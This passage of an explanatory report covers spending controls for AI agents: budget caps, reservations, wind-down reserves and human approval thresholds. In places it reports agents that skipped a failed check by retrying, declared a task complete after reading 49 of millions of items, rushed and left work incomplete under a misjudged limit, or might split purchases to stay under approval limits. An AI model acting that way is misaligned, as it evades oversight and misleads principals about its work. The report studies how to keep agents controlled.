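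The budget applies to an agent over a period, not to a task. An agent with $50 a day can spend all of it on its first task and have nothing left for the second. The daily total resets at midnight UTC, so the agent can also spend $50 just before then and another $50 just after.

Limits on the provider's account are harder to get around, because the provider refuses the call. Khan's examples include OpenAI's limits for whole organisations and Anthropic's for individual workspaces. Such limits can't cap one agent within a shared session or combine spending across several providers. A "budget" on an account page can also be just an alert. Amazon Web Services (AWS) budgets can cut off a service automatically, but only if the customer attaches an action to the threshold. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* describes five levels of maturity in controlling agents' costs, with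 account budgets and basic alerts at the second level and automatic cutoffs at the third.

Limits on model calls don't cover committed costs, such as the newspaper kiosk's PlayStation. Those need a limit where the payment happens. According to the documentation of Fireblocks, a company that provides digital currency wallets, its payment agent has no per-payment or per-period spending limit in its own code and never holds the keys to the money. The agent has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. Fireblocks checks each request against the customer's rules, which hold even if someone takes over the computer running the agent.

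The rules can limit the size of each payment, the total per hour or day, and the recipients, and can require a person's approval for large amounts. The wallet's balance also limits spending, so Fireblocks advises customers to keep it small and refill it on a schedule. However, the balance only limits spending between refills, so a wallet that the company tops up to $200 every Monday can lose $200 a week until somebody notices.

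The agent can check that the wallet contains enough money before paying, but this doesn't limit its spending. Without a rule on payment size, the agent will pay any price the merchant asks that the wallet can cover. Fireblocks also recommends that two people approve any change to the rules, so that nobody can quietly raise an agent's limit.

A payment card with its own limit works similarly for ordinary purchases. It is less exact because some merchants, such as hotels, can charge more than the amount first approved.

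### Checking afterwards or reserving the money first

Even a limit in the right place can fail if the software checks spending only after each call. Suppose the cap is $10, an agent has spent $9.60, and its next call will cost 80 cents. The software allows the call because $9.60 is below $10, then records a total of $10.40 and blocks the next one.

The alternative is to set the money aside before the call:

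1. Count the tokens the model will read, work out their price, and add the price of the longest reply the call allows.
2. Multiply by a safety margin to get the reservation, which might be $1 here.
3. Compare the reservation with the money left. Only 40 cents remain, so refuse the call.
4. If the reservation fits, subtract it from the balance before sending the call. When the actual charge is known, return the difference.

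Khan compared the two methods on a task in which the agent keeps retrying a failing step, with a cap of 2 cents. Five existing set-ups went over the cap in all 30 of their runs. Two of them tracked spending but checked it after each call, and the other three limited only the number of steps or turns. Khan's software, which reserves money before each call, did not go over in any run. Limits on steps or turns are a poor substitute for a money limit, since in a related test they let spending reach almost 14 times the cap.

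The model settings in the 2-cent test allowed very little randomness, so 30 runs of one set-up are closer to a single observation than to 30 independent ones. Khan's better evidence for reservations comes from 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness, in which the software never exceeded the cap or refused a call it should have allowed.

For one agent working alone, however, the two methods differ by at most the cost of one call. That is a lot with a 2-cent cap, but if the cap is $45 and calls cost 50 cents, the overshoot is about 1 per cent. Reservation matters more when several agents share a budget, or when a single action, such as a purchase, could cost as much as the whole cap.

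In Khan's second experiment, three sub-agents (agents working on parts of a larger task) shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each made one call costing 23 units. With an unprotected counter, all three checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, so all three calls went ahead and the total came to 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs.

Three stricter designs never exceeded the cap. The first was a shared counter, written in Python, that only one agent could use at a time, and agents had to reserve budget before each call. The second was the same design written in Rust, another programming language. The third, also in Rust, divided the budget into separate portions, and Khan tested it with two different caps. The unprotected counter went over by only 15 per cent, but the possible overshoot grows with the number of agents. If a hundred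 agents each see 50 cents left and start a 50-cent call at the same moment, they overspend by $49.50.

The Rust program's advantage is that the compiler rejects code that copies part of the budget or spends it twice, so a programmer can't do either by accident. A correctly written counter in any language enforces the cap equally well. Khan found that four lines of Python did as well as the Rust program for a single agent.

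Reserving money for the worst case can block calls that the budget could cover. Khan's default method typically set aside four to six times what the calls actually cost. In the sub-agent experiment, each call required a reservation of 31 units. Two reservations would have exceeded the budget of 60, so the locked Python counter let only one agent work, although two calls would have cost only 46. When the Rust program divided the 60 units into three portions of 20, no agent could start. With a budget of 100, all three ran and spent a total of 69.

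Perfect compliance isn't enough to show that a spending cap works well, because a cap that prevents any work from starting is never exceeded. In another test, with a cap of about half a cent, Khan's software blocked every call in all 30 runs. Khan acknowledges that very small budgets can block legitimate small tasks in this way.

Better estimates reduce the amount of money reserved unnecessarily. A method that learns from earlier calls reduced the typical reservation to about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought it almost level with the actual cost, but added one to two seconds to each call. With a large cap and one agent, even a crude estimate does little harm, because the software returns the unused money after each call and a shortage appears only near the end of the budget. But when many agents run at once, all their reservations tie up money at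 the same time.

A reservation can also be too small if it doesn't cover reasoning tokens, which many models now use to work through a problem and which the customer pays for but may not see. According to Khan, these can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible reply, and the usual limit on reply length doesn't cover them. Some providers have a separate limit on reasoning per call, and Khan recommends using it as the main control, with the session cap as a backup. The reservation then has to include the maximum reasoning cost, which makes it larger still.

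### Caps within caps, and bills that arrive late

A cap on each run doesn't limit how many runs go wrong. When 2 per cent of runs loop and each run is capped at $45, the example workload costs an average of about $7.20 per run, or $720 a day for a hundred runs. If a broken tool sent every run into a loop, the day's total would be $4,500 without any run exceeding its cap. A daily cap of $1,000 would limit that loss, and ordinary days would seldom reach it because it is about three standard deviations above the average daily cost.

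AWS recommends nested limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. A limit on each action, such as the maximum length of a reply or size of a payment, keeps one mistake from using up the task's budget, and a cap on each task keeps one bad run from using up the day's budget. The task cap has to include sub-agents' spending, or an agent could exceed it by delegating work.

A cap on the whole account should be the last limit to take effect, because it stops every agent at once, including those about to finish. Separate budgets avoid that problem but don't limit the total. Redpanda's default budget gives each agent its own allowance, so 20 agents with $50 a day each can spend $1,000 a day. Khan recommends setting a limit for each agent within the provider's overall limit.

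Enforcing a cap also requires an up-to-date total of what the agent has spent. AWS warns that billing data may reveal an overrun only days later. An agent that spends $20 an hour could spend another $960 during a two-day delay. The software enforcing the cap should therefore add up costs itself as each call finishes, using the token counts that the provider returns and the current prices. Redpanda's gateway does this and adjusts the price when a provider charges extra for a faster response or a very long input.

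Those token counts can be wrong or missing. For instance, when a program cancels a reply halfway through, the final count may never arrive. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over their cap. The average overshoot across all 1,000 was 14 per cent. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by an average of 138 per cent. Comparing the running total with the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23 per cent. Real bills may not be available so quickly, but comparing them regularly with the running total will still show whether the counts are drifting.

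Committed costs can also continue after the agent has stopped. If an agent rents a server and then reaches its token cap, the provider keeps charging for the server, and the agent is no longer running to switch it off. A limit on the card or wallet can block later payments, but the company may still owe the money. It's safer to set an end date for rented resources when the agent orders them, and to count the full cost up to that date against the cap.

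## What the agent should do as the budget runs out

A hard cap limits how much a run can lose, but it can also leave a job half done. How much harm that does depends on how the run ends. Software can kill the run, which stops the agent mid-task, or pause it and keep the agent's work so that the principal can let it continue. Alternatively, while some money remains, the agent can wind down by taking on no new work, leaving things in a safe state and reporting what is unfinished.

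### Killing, pausing and winding down

Killing a run needs the least software. In Docker's software for running agents, a developer can give an agent several budgets for money, tokens or time, and the first one to run out stops the run. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway that adds up the cost of a session and refuses the next model call once the total exceeds the budget. An agent can do nothing without its model, so the refusal leaves it no way to tidy up or report. (The gateway's count also expires after an hour by default, so a longer session may get its whole budget back.)

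When the budget runs out, the principal may learn that the agent has stopped only from an error message. A short notice from the agent helps a little. According to Anthropic, when a team using Claude in shared chat threads reaches its monthly spending limit, Claude stops and tells the person who made the request that it couldn't finish. That person can ask an administrator to raise the limit.

A pause preserves more, because the conversation and files survive and the agent can resume from the same point. But if the agent was partway through changing something that other people use, they are left with the unfinished change until somebody answers the agent.

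### A half-finished data migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 200,000 customer records to a new database. The agent works in 40 batches of 5,000 and locks the accounts in each batch while it moves them. Preparation costs $1 and each batch costs $2, so the whole job costs $81. The company expected to pay much less and set a hard cap of $40.

When spending reaches $40, the agent has moved 19 batches and is halfway through the 20th. Finishing the migration would cost another $41. If software kills the run instead, an engineer has to work out which of the 5,000 records have moved, delete the duplicates and unlock the accounts. That takes five hours at $80 an hour, or $400, and a new run then costs $43 for the preparation and the remaining 21 batches. Even if the company no longer wanted the new database, paying the $41 would be cheaper than going back to the old one, if that took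 as much cleaning up.

A pause avoids the engineer's work, but the accounts stay locked until someone raises the cap. If that costs the company $10 an hour in complaints and lost orders, a pause costs little when someone responds quickly, but one that lasts from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday costs $630.

An agent that winds down would stop after its 17th batch, before reaching the cap. It would then spend about $2 on checking the records and writing a report, for a total of $37. A later run would cost $1 for preparation and $46 for the remaining 23 batches.

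| Ending | Agent's bill for the whole migration | Total cost if someone responds after 1 hour | Total cost if someone responds after 63 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill, clean up and start again | $83 | $543 | $1,163 |
| Pause, then finish | $81 | $91 | $711 |
| Wind down, then finish later | $84 | $84 | $84 |

(The accounts also stay locked during the engineer's five hours, which adds $50 to both totals for killing the run.)

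Killing the agent does far less harm when its unfinished work affects nobody else. In the contract review, it would lose only the work on the contract in progress, if the agent had saved its notes on the others. The reserve for winding down matters most when an agent changes live data, makes bookings or rents equipment that somebody has to switch off.

### How large the reserve should be

The reserve has to pay for everything the agent must do after its last piece of ordinary work. In the migration, this means comparing the two databases, checking that no accounts are still locked and writing the report. Suppose past runs show that this usually costs $2 but exceeds $4 one time in twenty, and that a batch usually costs $2 but exceeds $3 one time in twenty. The company sets a $4 reserve, and the agent may start another batch only if

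money left ≥ high estimate for the next batch + reserve = $3 + $4 = $7.

After 16 batches the agent has spent $33. It has $7 left, which is just enough to start the 17th. After that batch it has $5 left, which is too little for another, so it winds down. The money can run out only if the last batch or the wind-down costs more than its high estimate. The agent runs out at most one time in ten, and probably much less often, because a cheap batch leaves more for the wind-down.

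The high estimates should come from the ends of past runs, where the longer history usually makes each step more expensive than average. If the work doesn't divide into batches, the reserve also has to cover finishing the current step or undoing it, whichever is cheaper.

A reserve stops some runs that would have finished on the money it holds back. In the example workload with a $45 cap and 2 per cent of runs looping, a $4 reserve stops ordinary work at $41. About 0.2 per cent of runs would have finished between $41 and $45. At $60 per finished task, losing them costs an average of 13 cents across all runs. The cap on its own would kill 2.8 per cent of runs, so the reserve pays for itself if each wind-down saves more than about $5 of cleanup. This assumes that an agent caught in a loop can still follow an instruction to wind down.

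A user can set OpenAI's Codex a goal, and it keeps working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). According to Shi's guide to the source code, the software adds a message when usage reaches the budget limit. The message tells the model to start no substantial new work and to summarise its attempts, its evidence, any obstacles and the best next step.

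Codex also records running out of budget separately from completing the goal. In Shi's example, an agent trying to speed up an online checkout has cut a measure of the checkout's slowest response times from 180 milliseconds to 130 when the budget runs out. The checkout is faster, but the record shows that the agent stopped because the budget ran out, so nobody should mistake the job for finished.

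The agent may not follow a message, so the software around it should also enforce the limit. It should compare the money left with the $7 and refuse to start another batch if too little remains, while still allowing the tools that the wind-down needs.

### A countdown and a pause

Anthropic offers developers a countdown that encourages an agent to wind down, and a separate cap that pauses it.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives the model a token countdown. A developer sets how many tokens the model may use to respond to one user message, however many steps that takes. Anthropic's servers then add a marker to the conversation showing how many tokens remain, and the model uses it to pace its work. Only the model receives the marker, so developers who want to follow the spending have to count tokens themselves.

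The countdown covers the text the model writes and the tool results it reads for the first time. It doesn't measure money, and it leaves out the earlier text that the model rereads at each step. In the earlier 100-step example, the model reads 5.15 million tokens, but the countdown would fall by only about 100,000.

Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed it when interrupting an action would do more harm than finishing it. A separate setting enforces a limit on the model's output, but only for each request, so a run of many requests has no enforced overall limit.

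The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that a model with a clearly insufficient budget may refuse the task, cut down its scope aggressively or stop early with a partial result. Its example is several hours of coding on 20,000 tokens, the lowest budget the system accepts. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals to try raising the budget first. It also recommends measuring how many tokens tasks use without a budget, then starting from the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds.

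Bookkeeping errors can also make the model finish early. If a developer's program sends the full history with every request and also reports a shrinking remaining budget, the countdown falls too quickly.

When a task budget runs out, the developer's program still has the conversation history. A message as short as "Continue." starts a new budget, although Anthropic notes that the earlier history currently counts against the new budget. A program that sends such messages automatically could keep an agent working long after the principal wanted it to stop.

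The pausing cap is part of Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent on its own servers. The developer sets a dollar cap when creating a session and can't add one later. The cap covers the cost of model tokens at list prices, including tokens used by sub-agents. Anthropic says the service checks the total before each model request and lets the request that crosses the cap finish, so a session with a 50-cent cap might pause at 53 cents. The overshoot is at most one request per active agent.

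*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates what happens when a cap is deliberately set too low. An agent had to research the market for software that monitors computer systems, and its instructions didn't limit how many sources it read. The session had a limit of 10 cents and paused at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and about 14 seconds of work. The service kept the conversation, the files and the state of the agent's tools. When Avilla raised the limit to $5.00, the agent resumed without a new message and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83.

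The pause lost nothing, but it left the principal with little information. The agent had not yet written any messages, so its search record was the only sign of progress. Anyone deciding whether to raise the limit would have had to guess that the job needed another $1.71. If the agent had wound down before pausing, it could have estimated the remaining cost.

Anthropic doesn't support task budgets in Managed Agents, so a principal who wants a report before the pause has to ask for it in the agent's instructions.

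### Whether to show the agent its budget

An agent can't plan around a limit it doesn't know about. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary agents often left most of their allowance unused. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, whether it was allowed 30 searches or 100. It stopped when it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

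Liu and colleagues added a Budget Tracker, which gives the agent advice at the start for four levels of remaining budget. With at least 70 per cent left, the agent should send three to five varied searches at once and open two or three promising pages. The advice becomes more restrictive as the budget shrinks, and below 30 per cent the agent should send one precise search and open at most one page. Below 10 per cent, it should make one more cheap call only if that is essential, and answer "None" if it is still uncertain and has no calls left. After each tool result, the software adds a line with the number of calls used and remaining.

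| Task and model | Limit on tool calls | Success without the tracker | Success with the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Retail customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Retail customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
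| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

On BrowseComp, an agent with the tracker and 10 calls per tool did about as well as one with 100 calls and no tracker, and cost 31 per cent less. When both had a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker made better use of its allowance but also used more of it, spending 6.8 cents per question compared with 5.2 cents for the other.

The tracker helped most on coding tasks with a limit of 50 calls. Agents with and without it used about 46 calls on average and cost nearly the same, so many agents without it were probably still working on a repair when the limit stopped them. An agent that knew the limit could submit what it had. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 2 to 2.5 percentage points. The tracker combines a countdown with advice, so the experiments don't show how much the countdown would help on its own.

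*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, provides the main evidence for hiding the budget. It describes a model that kept track of its context window, the maximum amount of text it can work with at once. When the model estimated that it was close to the limit, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room. Its estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

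An instruction at the start of the prompt didn't stop the model from rushing, so Cognition had to repeat it at the end. Cognition got better results by enabling a context window of a million tokens but using only 200,000, so the model behaved as if it had plenty of room.

Cognition gives no measurements of the hurrying, and its account covers one model and a limit on text, not money. The model also relied on its own wrong estimate, so an accurate countdown might have helped. Overstating the limit to an agent would be risky with money. An agent that believes it has $200 will plan for $200, and a hidden cap of $40 would stop it with no time to wind down.

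There is less evidence about newer models. Anthropic's June 2026 warning covered Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, among others, so an insufficient budget could still make models of that generation give up early. *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article from Anthropic, describes Cognition trusting Fable 5 to work through the night, which is weak evidence that hurrying has become less of a problem.

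Whether to show the budget probably depends mainly on how tight it is. In Liu and colleagues' coding tasks, the tracker added 18.6 percentage points when the budget was 50 calls, but only 7 when it was 70. In the customer-service tasks, average success rose most under the lowest limit, but the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose most under the highest. If a cap is close to what the task normally costs, the agent needs to know about it. If the cap is several times higher, few runs come near it, and *EcoAgent-Bench* found that a large visible allowance may encourage the agent to spend more. In that case it is enough to tell the agent the expected cost at the start and to warn it when the remaining budget covers only the reserve and one more step.

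Codex takes a middle approach for an agent that shares a budget with its sub-agents. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) gives settings with a limit of 100,000 tokens and reminders when 65,536 remain, then 32,768, and so on down to 512. When the budget runs out, the software stops all the agents. The last reminder leaves room for little more than a few sentences, so the agents have to start winding down after an earlier one.

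### Stopping because of the budget, and stopping by mistake

An agent that can look up its budget may still use it badly. *Agent in a Bottle* tested ten models on three jobs, with two runs of each. Every job contained millions of items, such as documents that the agent had to sort by whether a person or a language model had written them. The budget of 5 million tokens (with extra weight for output and less for cached text) was far too small for the agent to run its model on each item, so it had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small model of its own. Agents could check their remaining budget with a tool. They had instructions to do so regularly and a warning that the harness would stop them when the budget ran out.

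The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. In one run, it wrote that it needed to watch the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another and soon used up the budget. A reserve enforced by software would have stopped the script while the agent could still deliver something. Writing a crude but complete set of answers first and improving it later would also have helped.

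The researchers repeated all 21 stopped runs with the same stated budget but without the forced stop. Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting machine-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the same task rose from 0.500 to 0.800, and its score for extracting product details more than doubled to 0.386. Its score for judging whether products matched a shopper's search rose by only 0.074.

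The budget clearly hurt some runs, but it did not explain most of the weak results. In the original experiment, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below the same model answering items one at a time. Replacing the stopped runs with the repeated ones lowered that number only to 47. The large gains may also be partly due to luck, because the researchers repeated only the runs that had gone badly enough to hit the limit.

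In the other 39 runs, the agents ended the work themselves by marking the task complete, which was also the proper way to finish, so they didn't necessarily all give up. Their instructions prohibited asking a user for confirmation, so the experiment can't show whether they would otherwise have consulted a principal.

One of these runs does look like extreme abandonment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of about 2.6 million items with a tool that displayed the first 49 lines and a warning that more followed. Despite the warning, it treated those 49 items as the whole file, answered them and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left. A simple check that the number of answers matched the number of items would have prevented this. A larger budget would not have, because cost had nothing to do with the decision.

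Claude Sonnet 5 made a different mistake on the product-details job. In both runs, it gave the work to a small ready-made model that it had not trained for the task. One run used 4.68 million tokens and the other 1 million, and both scored less than half of what Sonnet 5 scored by answering directly. The money left at the end is therefore a poor guide to why an agent stopped. Repeating the task with a larger budget is a better test. If the agent then does more of the work, the budget was probably the cause, though one repeat can differ by chance. If it answers 49 items again, it has misread the task.

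## Requiring human approval for single actions above a set amount

A cap can't stop a bad purchase that fits within the budget. The PlayStation 5 that the newspaper kiosk's agent ordered cost about half of its starting $1,000, so a $1,000 cap would have allowed the order. A $100 approval threshold would have required the agent to ask a person first. Approval thresholds are mainly useful for committed costs, because a single model call usually costs too little to be worth reviewing.

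### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the agent wants to make a purchase of *A* dollars. Let *p* be the chance that the purchase is wrong, meaning that the principal would not have wanted it. Let *d* be the chance that the reviewer notices and refuses a wrong purchase, and *r* the share of the money that nobody could recover if it went ahead. A review then saves *A* × *p* × *d* × *r* on average. It costs *k*, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. Asking pays when the saving exceeds the cost, so the threshold is

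*A* > *k* / (*p* × *d* × *r*).

If 2 per cent of purchases are wrong, the reviewer notices 70 per cent of those and half the money is unrecoverable, review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.5 = $0.007 per dollar of the purchase price. If each review costs $3, the threshold is $3 / 0.007, or about $430. If the reviewer notices only 20 per cent of the wrong purchases, the saving falls to $0.002 per dollar and the threshold rises to $1,500.

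| Situation, with *k* = $3 | *p* | *d* | *r* | Ask above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 0.7 | 0.5 | $430 |
| Inattentive reviewer | 2% | 0.2 | 0.5 | $1,500 |
| Repeat order from a known supplier | 0.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 | $1,710 |
| First order from a new supplier | 10% | 0.7 | 0.5 | $86 |
| Payment that nobody can reverse | 2% | 0.7 | 1 | $214 |
| Purchase returnable for a 5% fee | 2% | 0.7 | 0.05 | $4,290 |

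The amounts differ so much that a single threshold will usually be wrong for most purchases. A company could start with a low threshold for new suppliers and irreversible payments, and a higher one for everything else. It can estimate *p* roughly from its records of returned, disputed or useless purchases.

### Refunds, subscriptions and cheap actions with expensive consequences

A refund helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If a seller gives full refunds for 30 days, but the company discovers only half of its wrong purchases by then, *r* is 0.5, the same as in the starting case. Fireblocks warns that an agent's digital currency transfers are irreversible once they are on the blockchain, so *r* is 1 for these payments unless the seller agrees to send the money back.

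The first payment on a recurring charge is a poor measure of its total cost. Each payment on a $40 monthly subscription is well below a $430 threshold, but a one-year contract commits the principal to $480. A free trial that turns into an annual plan costs nothing on the day the agent accepts it. The threshold should therefore apply to everything the principal will owe, including automatic renewals.

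Some cheap actions create much larger liabilities. Suppose an agent books a meeting room for $30, with a 5 per cent chance that the company will have to cancel and pay a $20,000 charge for the whole venue. The expected charge is $1,000, so the booking counts as a $1,030 purchase. A small company may want to require human approval even if the chance is far below 5 per cent, because a low expected charge doesn't rule out a loss the company couldn't survive.

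An agent can also accept a supplier's terms in an email that costs a fraction of a cent to write. No price threshold will catch that, so actions such as signing contracts need approval whatever they cost. This may not lead to many requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, a task of 500 actions would include four irreversible ones. That figure relies on Claude's classifications. Nearly half the actions were also in software engineering, so a purchasing agent would probably take irreversible actions more often.

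### How carefully people review requests

Most of the evidence about *d* comes from coding agents, which ask people to approve commands and file changes, not spending. Users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These approval rates don't by themselves show carelessness, because if 2 per cent of commands are wrong, a perfect reviewer still approves 98 per cent. The more important measure is the share of wrong commands that a reviewer stops, which Anthropic tested with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about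 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The threshold is about $1,760 if *d* is 0.17 and $6,000 if *d* is 0.05, with the other values unchanged. Real buyers may well do better than the testers, who had little to lose because they were working in a test environment on projects that weren't their own. A price is also easier to judge than a shell command. Fatigue may not account for the whole decline, because people who answer 50 requests in a session may differ from those who answer five. Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check.

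*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be sensible for code, which a developer can usually restore from an earlier version, but it works less well for a payment, which may be complete before anyone reacts.

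Some users have stopped reviewing requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request lacked the information the user needed to decide. For example, it might show the command to run a script but not what the script would do. For a purchase, the request should show the full cost including renewals, the seller, the refund terms and the part of the task that requires the purchase.

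In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. This is a problem for software that raises the threshold based on a person's past approvals, because someone who approved the last fifty purchases may have stopped reading the requests.

### An experiment that included spending

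The most relevant experiment is by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Each of its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond the goals, including two purchases: $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

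One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the goals, to the participant. Participants in the third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, one of which was spending money.

| Group | Average requests per person | Approved the insurance when asked | Approved the lounge pass when asked |
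|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 35% | 32% |
| A model filters the actions | 10.0 | 50% | 39% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 61% | 61% |

The people with the most requests were the strictest about the two purchases, whereas fatigue alone would have made them the most lenient. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone. People may also assume that a request they see after a filter or rule has already been checked in some way, although the experiment didn't test that.

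The result has other weaknesses. Nobody spent real money, and Yan recruited some of the third group separately instead of assigning everyone at random. The third group's percentages also leave out people whose rule settled the matter without a request. Leaving them out can't explain the whole difference for the insurance, because 19 of the group's 35 members approved it, so the approval rate would be 54 per cent even if everyone left out had refused.

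If a refusal counts as noticing, *d* for these purchases was about 0.65 in the strictest group and 0.39 in the third. This measure is imperfect because some participants may have wanted the insurance. People who approved every action spent about 142 seconds on all 18, or eight seconds each. At the $80 an hour used earlier for an engineer, eight seconds cost 18 cents, so most of a $3 review cost would have to come from the interruption and the delay.

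The strictest group completed 94.1 per cent of the required actions, so it also refused about 6 per cent of the actions the task needed. If 20 of 1,000 purchases are wrong, a reviewer who refuses good purchases at the same rate and has a *d* of 0.7 would stop 14 bad purchases and about 58 good ones. The formula leaves out the cost of these mistaken refusals. If each one wastes $10, they add about 58 cents to the cost of every review and raise the threshold from $430 to roughly $510.

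### Fewer requests, and better ones

The formula also treats *d* as fixed, but each extra request may lower it for the others. Suppose a company's $50 threshold produces so many requests that *d* falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The average saving from reviewing a $5,000 purchase then falls from $35 to $10. The small requests have made large purchases riskier, even though each might look worth reviewing on its own. It's probably safer to set the threshold somewhat above the formula's figure.

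Agent developers have reached similar views. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, responding to a US government consultation, argued for referring only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. In their own responses, Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a weakness of human approval. Attackers could also exploit this fatigue by getting an agent to send many harmless requests before a harmful one.

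An automated check can handle some requests before they reach a person. Anthropic's check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in its experiment with testers. If a similar check on purchases cost 3 cents and worked as well, it would be worth running on any purchase above about $3.40. Purchases may be harder to check, though, because often the only question is whether the principal agreed to them. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Yan's filtering model did refer both unrequested purchases to people, but many of those people approved them.

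Asking about several purchases together also reduces the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because a plan contains more to disagree with and a rejection may only be a request for changes, but they suggest that people read plans. It also helps if the reviewer can change a purchase instead of only accepting or refusing it, for example by reducing an order for 500 filters to 50. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and a mode that hands the action back to a person to edit.

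### Small purchases that add up

With an approval threshold of $50, an agent can make twenty purchases of $49 and spend $980 without asking anyone. At the starting values, reviewing one of these purchases on its own costs $3 and saves 34 cents. A single review of all twenty saves $6.86, so it would be worthwhile even if reading the longer list doubled the cost to $6.

The software should therefore keep a running total of the agent's spending since the last approval, and refer the next purchase to a person if it would take the total above the limit. With a limit of $430, the agent could make eight purchases of $49 and would have to ask before the ninth. By then the first eight have gone through, and the reviewer can only try to return them. If the agent can wait, it should put the small purchases in one basket and ask before buying any of them.

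Public procurement has had this problem for much longer. When contracts above a certain value need open bidding or extra review, contract values tend to bunch just below that threshold. Officials can keep a contract under it by splitting the purchase or slightly underestimating its cost. European Union law forbids splitting a purchase to avoid EU procurement thresholds.

Officials who split purchases usually do it knowingly, but an agent could do it without meaning to evade the limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when someone refuses a request. Anthropic describes an agent whose software release failed an automatic check, and which then tried again with an option that skipped the check. An agent that can't buy a $90 licence might similarly buy two $45 ones. After each blocked action, Claude Code receives an instruction to find a safer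 approach and not to work around the refusal. For spending, a running total is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the agent understanding what counts as a workaround.

The total also has to cover the right set of purchases. Documentation from the payments company Dakota describes separate limits for each payee and for all payees together. A program that checks only the payee limits could schedule payments that exceed the overall limit. Dakota's system counts scheduled payments against the period in which they fall due, so an agent can't use the same money twice by paying later.

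### Consent signed in advance

An agent may need to buy something when nobody is available to approve it, such as concert tickets that go on sale at 3 a.m. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a person record their consent beforehand. This record, called a mandate, carries a digital signature, so the companies handling the payment can detect any later change. Google announced AP2 in 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

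AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant verifies it. A payment mandate covers the amount and payment method, and the companies that provide and process the payment verify it.

If the person is present, they see the final basket and sign both mandates for that exact purchase. If they will be away, the process has more steps:

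1. The agent drafts "open" mandates containing conditions instead of a final purchase, such as the acceptable items and a maximum price.
2. The person reads and signs them on a screen that must run without a language model.
3. The agent finds a suitable offer and signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key.
4. The merchant and the payment companies compare the closed mandates with the open ones, using ordinary software, and reject the purchase if it breaks a condition.

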